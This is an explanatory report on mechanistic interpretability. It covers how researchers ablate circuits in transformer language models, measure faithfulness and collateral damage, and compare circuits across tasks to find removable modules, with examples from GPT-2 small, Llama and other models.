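# Removing task-specific circuits from transformers by ablation

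## What circuits, modules and ablation are

Circuit ablation is a way to find out what a part of a neural network does by switching that part off. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. This report covers transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For some narrow tasks, such as working out which of two people received a drink, researchers have found that a small fraction of the network, called a circuit, carries out most of the computation.

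The finding suggests a practical use. If circuits divide into modules that each serve one task, an engineer could delete the modules behind an unwanted behaviour and keep everything else. Testing whether transformers are organised this way is tricky, because showing that a circuit can do a task does not show that the task stops without it, so each claim needs its own experiment.

### The residual stream as a graph

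A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small conventional network that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how these parts fit together in a form that later circuit research has widely adopted. At every position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each head or MLP block takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the embedding plus the sum of all earlier outputs. The heads within a layer also make separate contributions, which are added together. This is equivalent to the textbook description,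 in which the heads' results are concatenated and multiplied by one output matrix, because that matrix can be split into one block per head.

Because the stream is a sum, one can list its terms. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the standard test model in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each. A head in the third layer receives 27 terms: the embedding, plus 13 outputs from each of the two layers before it. Each term is a direct connection from an earlier unit, even where it skips a layer. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) rewrote the whole model this way, as a graph of 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output) and 11,611 edges. An edge connects every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer, which run in parallel and so cannot receive each other's output.

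Researchers choose how finely to divide a model into nodes and edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the same model about 32,000 edges because it treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Most circuit diagrams use heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, and "component" below means one of these. Finer graphs use single neurons inside the MLP blocks, or features, which are directions in the model's activations that seem to stand for one thing. In the models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the graph has between 234 and 1,188 nodes at the component level and between 229,376 and 350,208 at the neuron level.

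A circuit is a small subgraph of this graph that is causally responsible for the model's behaviour on a task. "Small" is used loosely here. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers usually test only whether a set of components suffices, without claiming that it is the smallest such set. A module is a group of units (heads, neurons, features or parameter components) proposed to perform one function together. The same module might appear in the circuits for many tasks, and this possibility is the main reason to doubt that one task's circuit can be removed without affecting other tasks.

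"Task" also has a narrow meaning here. Conmy and colleagues define a task by a set of prompts on which the model shows some pattern (usually called clean prompts), a matching set on which the pattern is absent (corrupted prompts), and a metric. In one of their examples, GPT-2 small continues the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and the metric is the probability of the valid endings minus the probability of the invalid ones. A circuit for this task covers year ranges in one sentence frame, and the experiments provide no evidence about greater-than comparisons anywhere else.

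### Indirect object identification

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Their task, indirect object identification (IOI), uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured success by the logit difference, which is the raw score the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, presumably because accuracy requires the right name to outscore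 every other token, not just the other name.

One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output what is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that carry out a similar procedure. They worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal along one path at a time to see which heads the answer depended on.

- **Duplicate token heads** are active at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position, which signals a repeat.
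- **Previous token heads** and **induction heads** reach the same result by a longer route. The former copy information about "John" onto the token after it, and the latter match the second "John" to that spot.
- **S-inhibition heads**, four of them (S for subject), pick up the signal at the end of the prompt and alter the queries of the name movers, so that these attend less to "John".
- **Name mover heads**, three of them, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
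- **Negative name movers**, two of them, push against the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's bets.

The seventh group consists of backup name movers, which take over only when the ordinary ones are gone.

Each group is a natural candidate for a module, and there is good evidence for some of the roles. When Wang and colleagues fed names through the output matrices of the name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But copying names is useful for much besides identifying indirect objects, so a group with a clear function may serve more than one task. The circuit also consists only of attention heads, 26 in all, and depends on the MLP blocks to work. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running, and found that the model could not do IOI at all when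 they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer.

### What ablation replaces, and where

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) so that the information in those numbers is lost. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is the crudest method, and Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later units may rely on an earlier unit's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the information in question.

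Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters a lot. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. Averaging over IOI prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, since that is true of all of them. They also averaged within each template to preserve grammatical information.

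Resample ablation, also known as activation patching, replaces an activation with the one from a single corrupted prompt, for instance "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this method because it lets the experimenter choose what to delete. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the correct answer and isolates the components that track who the indirect object is, while replacing the names with three new ones disrupts everything specific to IOI. Resample ablation also tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

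The choice of ablation therefore helps to define the task. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) say that a researcher studying IOI should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that decision as given. Faithfulness scores can change considerably with such choices.

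The experimenter also chooses whether to ablate a node or an edge. Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later unit, while ablating an edge changes it for only one receiver. To ablate the edge from head A to head B, for example, the experimenter replaces A's term in the sum that reaches B, and all other units still receive A's real output. Edge ablation is useful when a component does several jobs, because the experimenter can cut the connection that serves the target task and keep the others.

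Weights, the fixed numbers learned in training, are a third place to cut. Setting a head's entire output matrix to zero has the same effect as zero-ablating its node on every prompt, and pruning is this sort of permanent deletion. An edge has no weights of its own to delete. Elhage and colleagues describe the link between two layers as a "virtual weight", the product of the sender's output matrix and the receiver's input matrix, and both matrices also serve other connections. Li, Davies and Nadeau treat edge ablation as more general than weight masking because it can cut channels that no particular weight represents. However, edge ablation must be applied each time the model runs. Resample ablation also needs a suitable corrupted prompt for every input, so it works well for measurement but is awkward to use in a deployed model.

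### Faithfulness, removal effect, collateral damage, specificity

Four numbers describe how a circuit performs. The formulas here follow *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), which calls the removal effect "kill" and specificity "net". Y(S) is the model's average score on a task when the experimenter patches the set of components S with values from corrupted prompts. S can be empty, the circuit, the rest (every candidate component outside the circuit), or all candidates.

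Faithfulness = [Y(rest) − Y(all)] / [Y(nothing) − Y(all)]

Removal effect = [Y(nothing) − Y(circuit)] / [Y(nothing) − Y(all)]

Collateral damage = the average removal effect of the same circuit on the other tasks, counting any improvement as zero

Specificity = removal effect on the target task (capped at 1) − collateral damage

Faithfulness is the share of performance that remains when only the circuit works normally, and the removal effect is the share lost when everything except the circuit works normally. Each task in the collateral average has its own prompts and denominator. Because of the cap, a circuit gets no extra credit for doing more harm than patching every component would. Counting improvements as zero prevents a gain on one task from offsetting a loss on another.

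Some invented logit differences show the arithmetic.

| Components patched | Target task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| All candidates | 0 | 0 |
| Everything outside the circuit | 3.2 | |
| The circuit | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Faithfulness is 3.2/4 = 0.8, which most researchers would take as a sign of a decent circuit. The removal effect is (4 − 2.8)/4 = 0.3. The second task falls from 5 to 4, so collateral damage is 0.2 and specificity is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Ablating this circuit is a poor way to remove the behaviour. With an average difference of 2.8, the model would still favour the right answer by about 16 to 1, so a user might notice no change in the target behaviour while something else had become slightly worse.

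Other papers compute these quantities differently. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a baseline, and report that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of performance. Li and Subramani use accuracy, and compare the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of components of the same size and type, because removing any components takes away some of the model's capacity. Their "specificity gap" is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop when other tasks' circuits are ablated, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate one circuit and compare its effects across tasks. Li and Subramani's version shows whether a task depends on its own circuit in particular, but ablating a circuit that passes this test could still seriously harm other tasks.

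### A path and a cut

The removal effect of a circuit equals one minus the faithfulness of everything outside it. In the example, the rest of the model scores 2.8 out of 4 alone, a faithfulness of 0.7. The circuit's removal effect is therefore only 0.3, even though its own faithfulness is 0.8. If the components' contributions added up, the circuit's faithfulness and its removal effect would be equal. Here the circuit and the remainder can each do most of the task, so their faithfulness scores sum to 1.5, and the excess over 1 measures how much they duplicate each other.

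Wang and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a model contains two identical, disjoint circuits and the task succeeds if either one works. Each circuit has perfect faithfulness, but removing either one alone has no effect. High faithfulness requires one working path from input to output, while stopping the task requires cutting every such path. Li, Davies and Nadeau make the same distinction between a "vertical path" and a horizontal "cut". The mismatch can also run the other way. In a chain of three components where each needs the one before it, removing the middle one stops the task (removal effect 1), but the middle one can't perform the task by itself (faithfulness 0).

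Heimersheim and Nanda analyse the same asymmetry with logic gates. Suppose component C depends on A and B. If C needs both (an AND gate), corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so the experimenter finds both. If C needs only one (an OR gate), corrupting A changes nothing because B is still intact, and vice versa. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run instead exposes both inputs of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore combines patching in both directions to recover complete gates of either kind.

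Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, completeness. A circuit is complete if it and the full model respond alike whenever the same part of the circuit is knocked out in both. In the two-circuit model, one circuit alone fails this test, because knocking out all of it leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model still performs the task. There are far too many possible subsets to check them all, but when Wang and colleagues searched their own IOI circuit greedily, they found subsets for which the two responses differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

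The evidence for published circuits is mostly about paths. Miller and colleagues list how seven well-known studies tested their circuits. Four patched everything outside the circuit and checked that the model could still do the task, and three restored clean activations inside a corrupted run. None of the tests in the table removed the circuit from a working model, which is the operation that matters to someone who wants to remove a behaviour.

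Cuts are easy to find if damage to other tasks does not count. In Wang and colleagues' early experiments, GPT-2 small could still perform IOI after losing any single MLP block except the one in the first layer. That block is a near-perfect cut for the task, but it is very unlikely to be specific to indirect objects. A useful cut has to pass through components or edges that other tasks can do without. Li, Davies and Nadeau, in the first attempt to remove an unwanted behaviour this way, therefore trained their set of cuts to preserve performance on ordinary text.

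## Finding modules by comparing the circuits of different tasks

Comparing circuits is the most direct way to look for parts of a model that other tasks don't depend on. A researcher traces a circuit for each of several tasks in the same model, then treats the units that appear in more than one circuit as shared modules and the rest as task-specific. If task A's circuit contains heads 1, 2, 3 and 4, and task B's contains heads 3, 4 and 5, then heads 3 and 4 form the shared module. To remove task A and keep task B, the researcher would start by ablating heads 1 and 2.

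Most studies report overlap as intersection over union (IoU, also called the Jaccard index), which is the number of units the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. In the example it is 2/5, or 0.4. If one circuit is much smaller than the other, the IoU is low even when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, so some researchers also divide the number of shared units by the size of the smaller circuit. Both measures rise with circuit size. If two circuits each contain a random 10% of a model's units, their expected IoU is about 0.05, and at 40% it is 0.25.

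### Two early comparisons

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task that looks quite different. Its prompt gives one solved example, lists three objects with their colours (say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter), and asks for the colour of one of them. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small does poorly on this task. The medium model always answered with one of the three colours, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

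Merullo and colleagues traced the IOI and Colored Objects circuits with path patching, keeping the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to steer the mover heads. Only the IOI circuit uses three inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from the wrong answer, and one negative mover. The Colored Objects circuit instead has three "content gatherer" heads, which steer the movers towards the right answer. However, they found essentially no overlap between the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. They patched only paths between attention heads, so the 78% doesn't count any sharing of MLP blocks.

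Merullo and colleagues' best evidence for a shared procedure comes from an intervention on Colored Objects. The inhibition heads were also active on this task, but they attended to all the colours at once, and replacing their output slightly improved the model's answers. When the researchers adjusted the four heads that only the IOI circuit uses, so that these heads suppressed the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. Unlike counting shared heads, this intervention tests how the parts interact. It also shows that a head outside a task's circuit may still be active during the task, and that changing it can greatly affect accuracy.

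Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, chose three much more similar tasks: continuing a sequence of numerals, number words or months. The three circuits in GPT-2 small share several important heads, including 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 (layer, then head). Head 4.4 links ordered sequence members. When the prompt contained ordered months and shuffled numerals, the head attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral. Head 7.11 appears to carry this information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes its successor. Removing any one of these heads from the circuit lowered performance on every task, by 28% to 73%.

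Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, and ablated the heads of each sequence circuit while the model did arithmetic. The model failed on 92–100% of two-digit addition and subtraction prompts, compared with 20–33% when they ablated random components. They conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. This may be right, but the circuits were large (80 to 100 components) and all the prompts they describe involve sequences or mathematics. If the ablated model also failed to complete ordinary sentences, the arithmetic failures would show only that those heads are necessary for nearly everything the model does.

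### Ten string-editing circuits

It is hard to say in advance how much IOI and Colored Objects ought to share. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, avoided this problem by using tasks with known relationships. They trained a small encoder-decoder transformer (one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output), with about 58 million parameters, on PCFG SET, a synthetic dataset of string-editing instructions. It has ten operations:

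| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| append | A B, C D | A B C D |
| prepend | A B, C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | A B, C D | C D |
| remove_second | A B, C D | A B |

The trained model got at least 94% of prompts right on each of the six single-string operations, and between 83% and 99.9% on the others. For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues then learned a mask, an on/off switch for every neuron, that keeps few neurons while reproducing the full model's output. The kept neurons form the circuit, and the rest stay fixed at their average over prompts for that operation. The copy circuit was the smallest, with about 13% of the neurons, and the prepend circuit the largest, with 39%. The method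 seems to find circuits reliably, since it recovered every neuron in four tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and five runs on prepend with different random seeds gave the same circuit.

Next they ran each circuit on the other operations. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90% of the time and the echo circuit 83%, and the swap circuit also did well. The shift circuit scored only 16% and the reverse circuit 0%. The copy circuit could not repeat or swap, even though repeating a string is just copying it twice. Among the two-string operations, the remove_first circuit could also do remove_second, but not vice versa, and the prepend circuit did fairly well on all four. The other circuits also contain most of the copy circuit's neurons. These results fit the idea that copying is a module inside echo, repeat and swap.

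Scores averaged over whole outputs exaggerate how well circuits transfer. Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness here as the similarity between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 over all tokens, but 0.01 on the tokens where copying and swapping give different answers. Swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so a circuit that copies the string still gets every symbol in between right, which is three out of five in a five-symbol string.

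The copy circuit may also be insensitive to the instruction for a reason unrelated to modules. Every prompt used to find it began with the word "copy", so the circuit could work without processing the instruction, and the fixed averages that replace activations outside it may contain whatever the model normally encodes about copying. Mondorf and colleagues kept these averages when they tested the circuit on other operations, so the instruction in a swap prompt may have had no way to affect the circuit's output. When they repeated the work with zero ablation, the pattern among the single-string operations disappeared, so the finding depends on the kind of ablation.

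The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether one could do the other's task. Most pairs had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. This is more than chance for the smaller circuits. Random circuits the size of copy and repeat, which contain 13% and 20% of the neurons, would have an IoU of about 0.09. Among the single-string operations, the reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped most, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42, but they could rarely do each other's tasks. The swap circuit reversed strings correctly 27% of the time, and the reverse circuit swapped correctly 1% of the time.

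Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by taking the union of their neurons. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits performed echo with 78% accuracy, though neither circuit could do it alone. The union of swap and repeat reversed strings 56% of the time, compared with 27% and 12% separately. But the same union scored 0% on repeat, although it contained every neuron of the repeat circuit, which scored 86% alone. The added neurons may interfere, or the problem may come from the neurons outside the union, which are set to their averages on the first circuit's task (here, swap). Mondorf and colleagues take the new abilities as a sign of "some degree of modularity", which seems about right, since combining fully modular circuits would not destroy an ability that one of them had alone.

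Like most faithfulness tests, these experiments ran circuits alone, so they don't show whether deleting the neurons found only in the swap circuit would stop the full model from swapping. The method doesn't guarantee complete circuits either, so the model may have other ways to do each task.

### A vocabulary of modules

Pairwise comparison gets unwieldy as the number of tasks grows. He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed building a reusable list of modules instead, so that a researcher who traces a new circuit can look up its parts. They set five criteria for a good list:

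- Consistency: a module does the same thing in different tasks. The score is the largest share of tasks for which descriptions of the module agree.
- Locality: a module's units sit close together in the model and behave alike.
- Reusability: the module appears in the circuits of many tasks. The score is the share of tasks whose circuits contain all of it.
- Composability: when one module feeds another, the second uses what the first provides. He and colleagues estimate this from the mutual information between their outputs.
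- Globality: the total number of modules, and the number in any one circuit, stay below set limits.

ModCirc converts each task into multiple-choice questions and takes the ten nodes with the highest attribution in each layer as that task's circuit. It then intersects the circuits in pairs and keeps every overlap of more than one node. A graph neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to improve locality and composability, divides the overlaps into connected modules. A language model such as GPT-4 then describes each module based on the words on which the module is most active.

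He et al. tested ModCirc on an 8-billion-parameter medical language model. Its modules scored between 0.32 and 0.37 on reusability, compared with at most 0.21 for simpler ways of grouping nodes. ModCirc did not clearly outperform these methods on consistency (0.26 to 0.40) or composability. A typical module therefore appeared in about a third of the circuits and kept the same description in well under half of the tasks. Reusability rose from about 0.20 to 0.40 when the number of nodes per layer increased from 5 to 15, so some of it may come from circuit size, since larger circuits overlap more by chance.

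The results on known circuits look better. After training on four other language tasks in GPT-2 small, ModCirc recovered 23 of 25 components of the IOI circuit and 7 of 8 components of a circuit for forming acronyms. Its descriptions of modules are vague, though. One module, which contains two name movers and an S-inhibition head, is labeled "extracting and assessing contextual relevance", which could describe much of what a language model does. Head 9.9 belongs to both circuits, and copies names in one and capital letters in the other. This overlap is useful to know about before deleting the head, but the main experiments did not test how ablating modules affects different tasks.

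### Starting from one task and searching for others

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, reversed the usual order by finding a mechanism in one task and then searching ordinary text for other uses of it. They studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which can follow instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". This requires keeping track of how many words remain. They swapped activations between prompts with different target lengths and found that layer 18 is the last layer in which the model uses the length stored at the token "-word". Only three heads in that layer carry much information forward from this token, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears its target length.

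They then used the layer's attention output to build probes that each respond at a given distance from the end of a sentence, and ran them on 10,000 passages from a large text corpus and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded strongly near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, cells in text tables, and lines of haiku. In most of these cases the target length is not given, so the model has to infer it. A researcher comparing circuits for a fixed list of tasks would probably not have thought to include these.

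The evidence for reuse is weaker than the evidence for the original mechanism. In one further causal experiment, on repeated strings of equal length, Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the model stores the length at the end of each string. For tweets, tables and haikus, their only evidence is the probe's activity. Activity alone does not establish that a task depends on a head, since Merullo and colleagues' inhibition heads were also active on Colored Objects, where they slightly hurt performance. Ablating the three heads while the model fills in a table would show whether that task depends on them.

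### Shared nodes, different edges

Two circuits can use the same components (nodes) but connect them through different edges. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured node and edge overlap in models that grade text. They traced circuits for five judgement tasks, including grammaticality, sentence similarity and the sentiment of reviews. When they limited each circuit in Gemma-3-12B to its 200 most important edges, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their nodes. Edge overlap was well below node overlap for every pair of tasks and at every circuit size they tried.

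This could help removal by edge ablation, which can spare a shared head. But some gap between the two measures is inevitable, because a few dozen components can connect in many ways. Feldhus and colleagues ranked about 1.46 million candidate edges for the grammaticality task alone. The choice of edges is also unstable in the larger models. When they split one task's data in half and traced a circuit on each half, the same components tended to appear but the top edges varied. They attribute this to several equivalent routes through the model. An edge that appears in only one task's circuit may therefore be one of several that could serve the same function, and cutting it might not affect the task.

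A part found in only one circuit need not be specific to a task, because circuits can differ even when the task and its central mechanism are the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits for copying text, traced on inputs from different frequency bands. The circuits differed, but they shared a core that included every induction head in Pythia-1b, a small open model, and seven of eight in Pythia-410m.

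### A shared algorithm or general machinery

Overlap between two circuits has at least three possible explanations. The model may use the same algorithm for both tasks. The shared components may be ones that every task needs, like the first MLP block in GPT-2 small. Or the tracing method may tend to select certain components whatever the task. Li and Subramani found signs of this last problem. Circuits that one method traced for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, while circuits that two methods traced for the same task had an IoU of only 0.23.

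Some studies therefore use stricter criteria than raw overlap. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for heads common to sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) and lying. To count as shared, a head must rank among the most important on both tasks, using prompts with unrelated content, and must push the residual stream in a similar direction on both. The study compares the overlap with chance, including chance within each layer, because important heads often cluster at certain depths. These criteria exclude a head that merely happens to be active in both tasks, but a head that does the same thing in every task could still meet them.

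Telling a shared algorithm from general machinery takes a third task. Suppose tasks A and B are thought to share an algorithm. Task C should resemble them in length, format and difficulty, but should call for a different procedure. The two explanations then make different predictions:

| Test | Shared algorithm | General machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Trace task C's circuit | C uses little of what A and B share | C uses most of it |
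| Ablate what A and B share | A and B fail, C mostly survives | All three fail |
| Copy activations of the shared part from an A prompt into a B prompt | B's answer changes as the algorithm predicts | B's answer is disrupted or stays the same |

The ablation needs a matched random control, like the one Li and Subramani use, and prompts that weren't used to find the circuits. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that a task the model barely manages will look unharmed because accuracy cannot fall below its floor. It also warns that apparent specificity to a task can fail to replicate even when the main effect does. Task C should therefore be one the model does well, and the result should hold on more than one set of prompts.

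Feldhus and colleagues came close to this design. They traced circuits for the same judgement in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a yes/no answer, and treated the intersection as a shared evaluator and the rest as formatting. Ablating the intersection stopped the models from judging. In four of the five models, it usually harmed factual knowledge less than ablating a random set of the same size did. They also copied the intersection's activations from a prompt that earned the top rating into a yes/no prompt that should get a negative answer. In Qwen2.5-7B this flipped the verdict in at least 99% of pairs on three of the tasks, as expected if the evaluator is shared. In Gemma-3-27B it flipped 97% of verdicts on sentence similarity but fewer than 1% on whether one sentence follows from another. Feldhus and colleagues attribute such failures to the formatting stage, but acknowledge that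 the intersection itself may depend on the format.

Either explanation makes the overlap a bad target for ablation. Ablating general machinery harms every task, and ablating a shared algorithm removes task B along with task A. Parts found only in task A's circuit are better candidates, such as the three inhibition heads and the negative mover that distinguish IOI from Colored Objects. Comparing circuits can identify these candidates, but whether ablating them would remove the model's ability to do IOI and leave other tasks intact depends on what the rest of the model does without them.

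## Finding modules without choosing tasks first

Comparing circuits reveals only the modules that the chosen tasks use. Researchers choose tasks that make sense to people, but a model trained to predict text may divide its work differently. For example, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that help it add numbers. The model uses many of the same neurons for questions about hours, months and weekdays, so someone who had studied only calendar questions could easily have mistaken them for calendar neurons. Other groups of neurons do jobs that nobody would think to list as a task, such as making the word "fraction" less likely.

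Some researchers therefore start by grouping the units that seem to work together, either by running the model on ordinary text or by looking only at its weights, and then try to find out what each group does. This avoids the bias in the choice of tasks, but without a task's right answers, researchers have no clear prediction of what ablating a group should damage. Many clustering algorithms also return clusters whether or not the model has modules.

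### Neuron communities

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of MLP neurons that the model uses together again and again. They ran it on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. On each prompt they scored every neuron's contribution to the prediction at the last token:

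score = | h × ∂ log p / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top-ranked token. The derivative is the rate at which log p changes with h, so the product estimates how much log p would change if h fell to zero. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

Next they built a graph linking neurons that often appeared together on these lists. Raw counts would be misleading, because two neurons that are important on many prompts will often coincide by chance. If each made the list on 1% of ten million prompts, they would coincide on about 1,000 prompts even if they were unrelated. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted each count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the chance level. They kept a link only if its z-score was at least 8 and the neurons had coincided at least five times. In the example, the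 standard deviation is about 32, so the two neurons would need to coincide on about 1,250 prompts to be linked.

The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing a graph into densely linked groups, then produced candidate communities. Low values of its resolution setting produce large groups, and high values split them into smaller ones. No single value suits every mechanism, so the researchers ran the algorithm at six values and pooled the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons. Each run puts a neuron in exactly one group, even if the neuron does several jobs, and pooling partly offsets this limitation. The researchers left out 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared on the list for more than a fifth of all prompts.

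They tested the communities on ten million new prompts by zero-ablating neurons at the last token. They measured damage by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after ablation, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A community counts as explaining a prompt in a given set of layers if it passes three tests there. The last column of the table gives the median results for one community on prompts that end in "an".

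| Test | MLP neurons ablated in those layers | KL divergence needed to pass | Result for "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

Without the layer test, any group of MLP neurons in those layers would seem sufficient on a prompt where those neurons did nothing.

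The community in the table has six neurons, spread over six layers, and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers, preserved most predictions on a random sample of 8,000 prompts. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. In these layers the community is therefore both a path and a cut for the behaviour. Researchers testing hand-traced circuits have rarely looked for both.

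Testing the neurons one at a time would have missed this. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off except for the always-on ones. Removing any single neuron left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing the strongest neuron along with one particular partner raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. They call this redundant voting, because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

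It is less clear how much else would break if the "an" neurons were deleted. The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, of which 99.7% ended in "an". That percentage may overstate how specific the community is, because a prompt counts only if the community is sufficient as well as necessary. If ablation ruined a prediction that also depended on other neurons in those layers, that prompt would fail the sufficiency test and not be counted. Shilov and colleagues also tested only prompts where at least one of a community's neurons had made the top-five lists, and they ablated neurons only at the last token, while a permanent deletion would act at every position. Measuring the side effects would require ablating the community throughout ordinary text and recording every change.

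Overall, the communities explain 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A prompt counts even if a community explains the contribution of only one layer, with every other layer left intact. Coverage falls to 8.7% when a single community has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% with twelve. Some coverage also arises by chance. In a smaller experiment, communities with shuffled members covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The remaining prompts may depend on computations that involve many neurons, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. For example, it can't find a community that works across several token positions, because it analyzes only the last one.

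Most communities do much narrower jobs than the behaviours an engineer might want to remove. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort 5,281 communities by function. It assigned 42% to common phrases such as "each other" and another 20% to suppressing particular words. Only 3.7% handled retrieval or computation, including addition and multiplication. Grammar communities made up 2.9% of the total but accounted for 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained. Some labels may be wrong, but these proportions suggest that many of the studied model's small reusable parts are closer to single rules of usage than to whole tasks.

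### Clustering heads by their weights

Shilov and colleagues' communities depend on the text they used. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoided choosing any text by working from the weights alone. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study.) The method measures how well the output of one component matches the input of a later one:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

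W is the earlier component's output matrix and R is the later one's input matrix, so RW is the virtual weight between them. ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C is zero if the later component reads none of the directions that the earlier one can write to, and it rises as the two use more of the same directions. For randomly oriented matrices, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream (768 in GPT-2 small). Elhage and colleagues had used this score on a few pairs of heads. Wang computed it for every pair of heads, neurons and embedding matrices, which takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small on one consumer graphics card.

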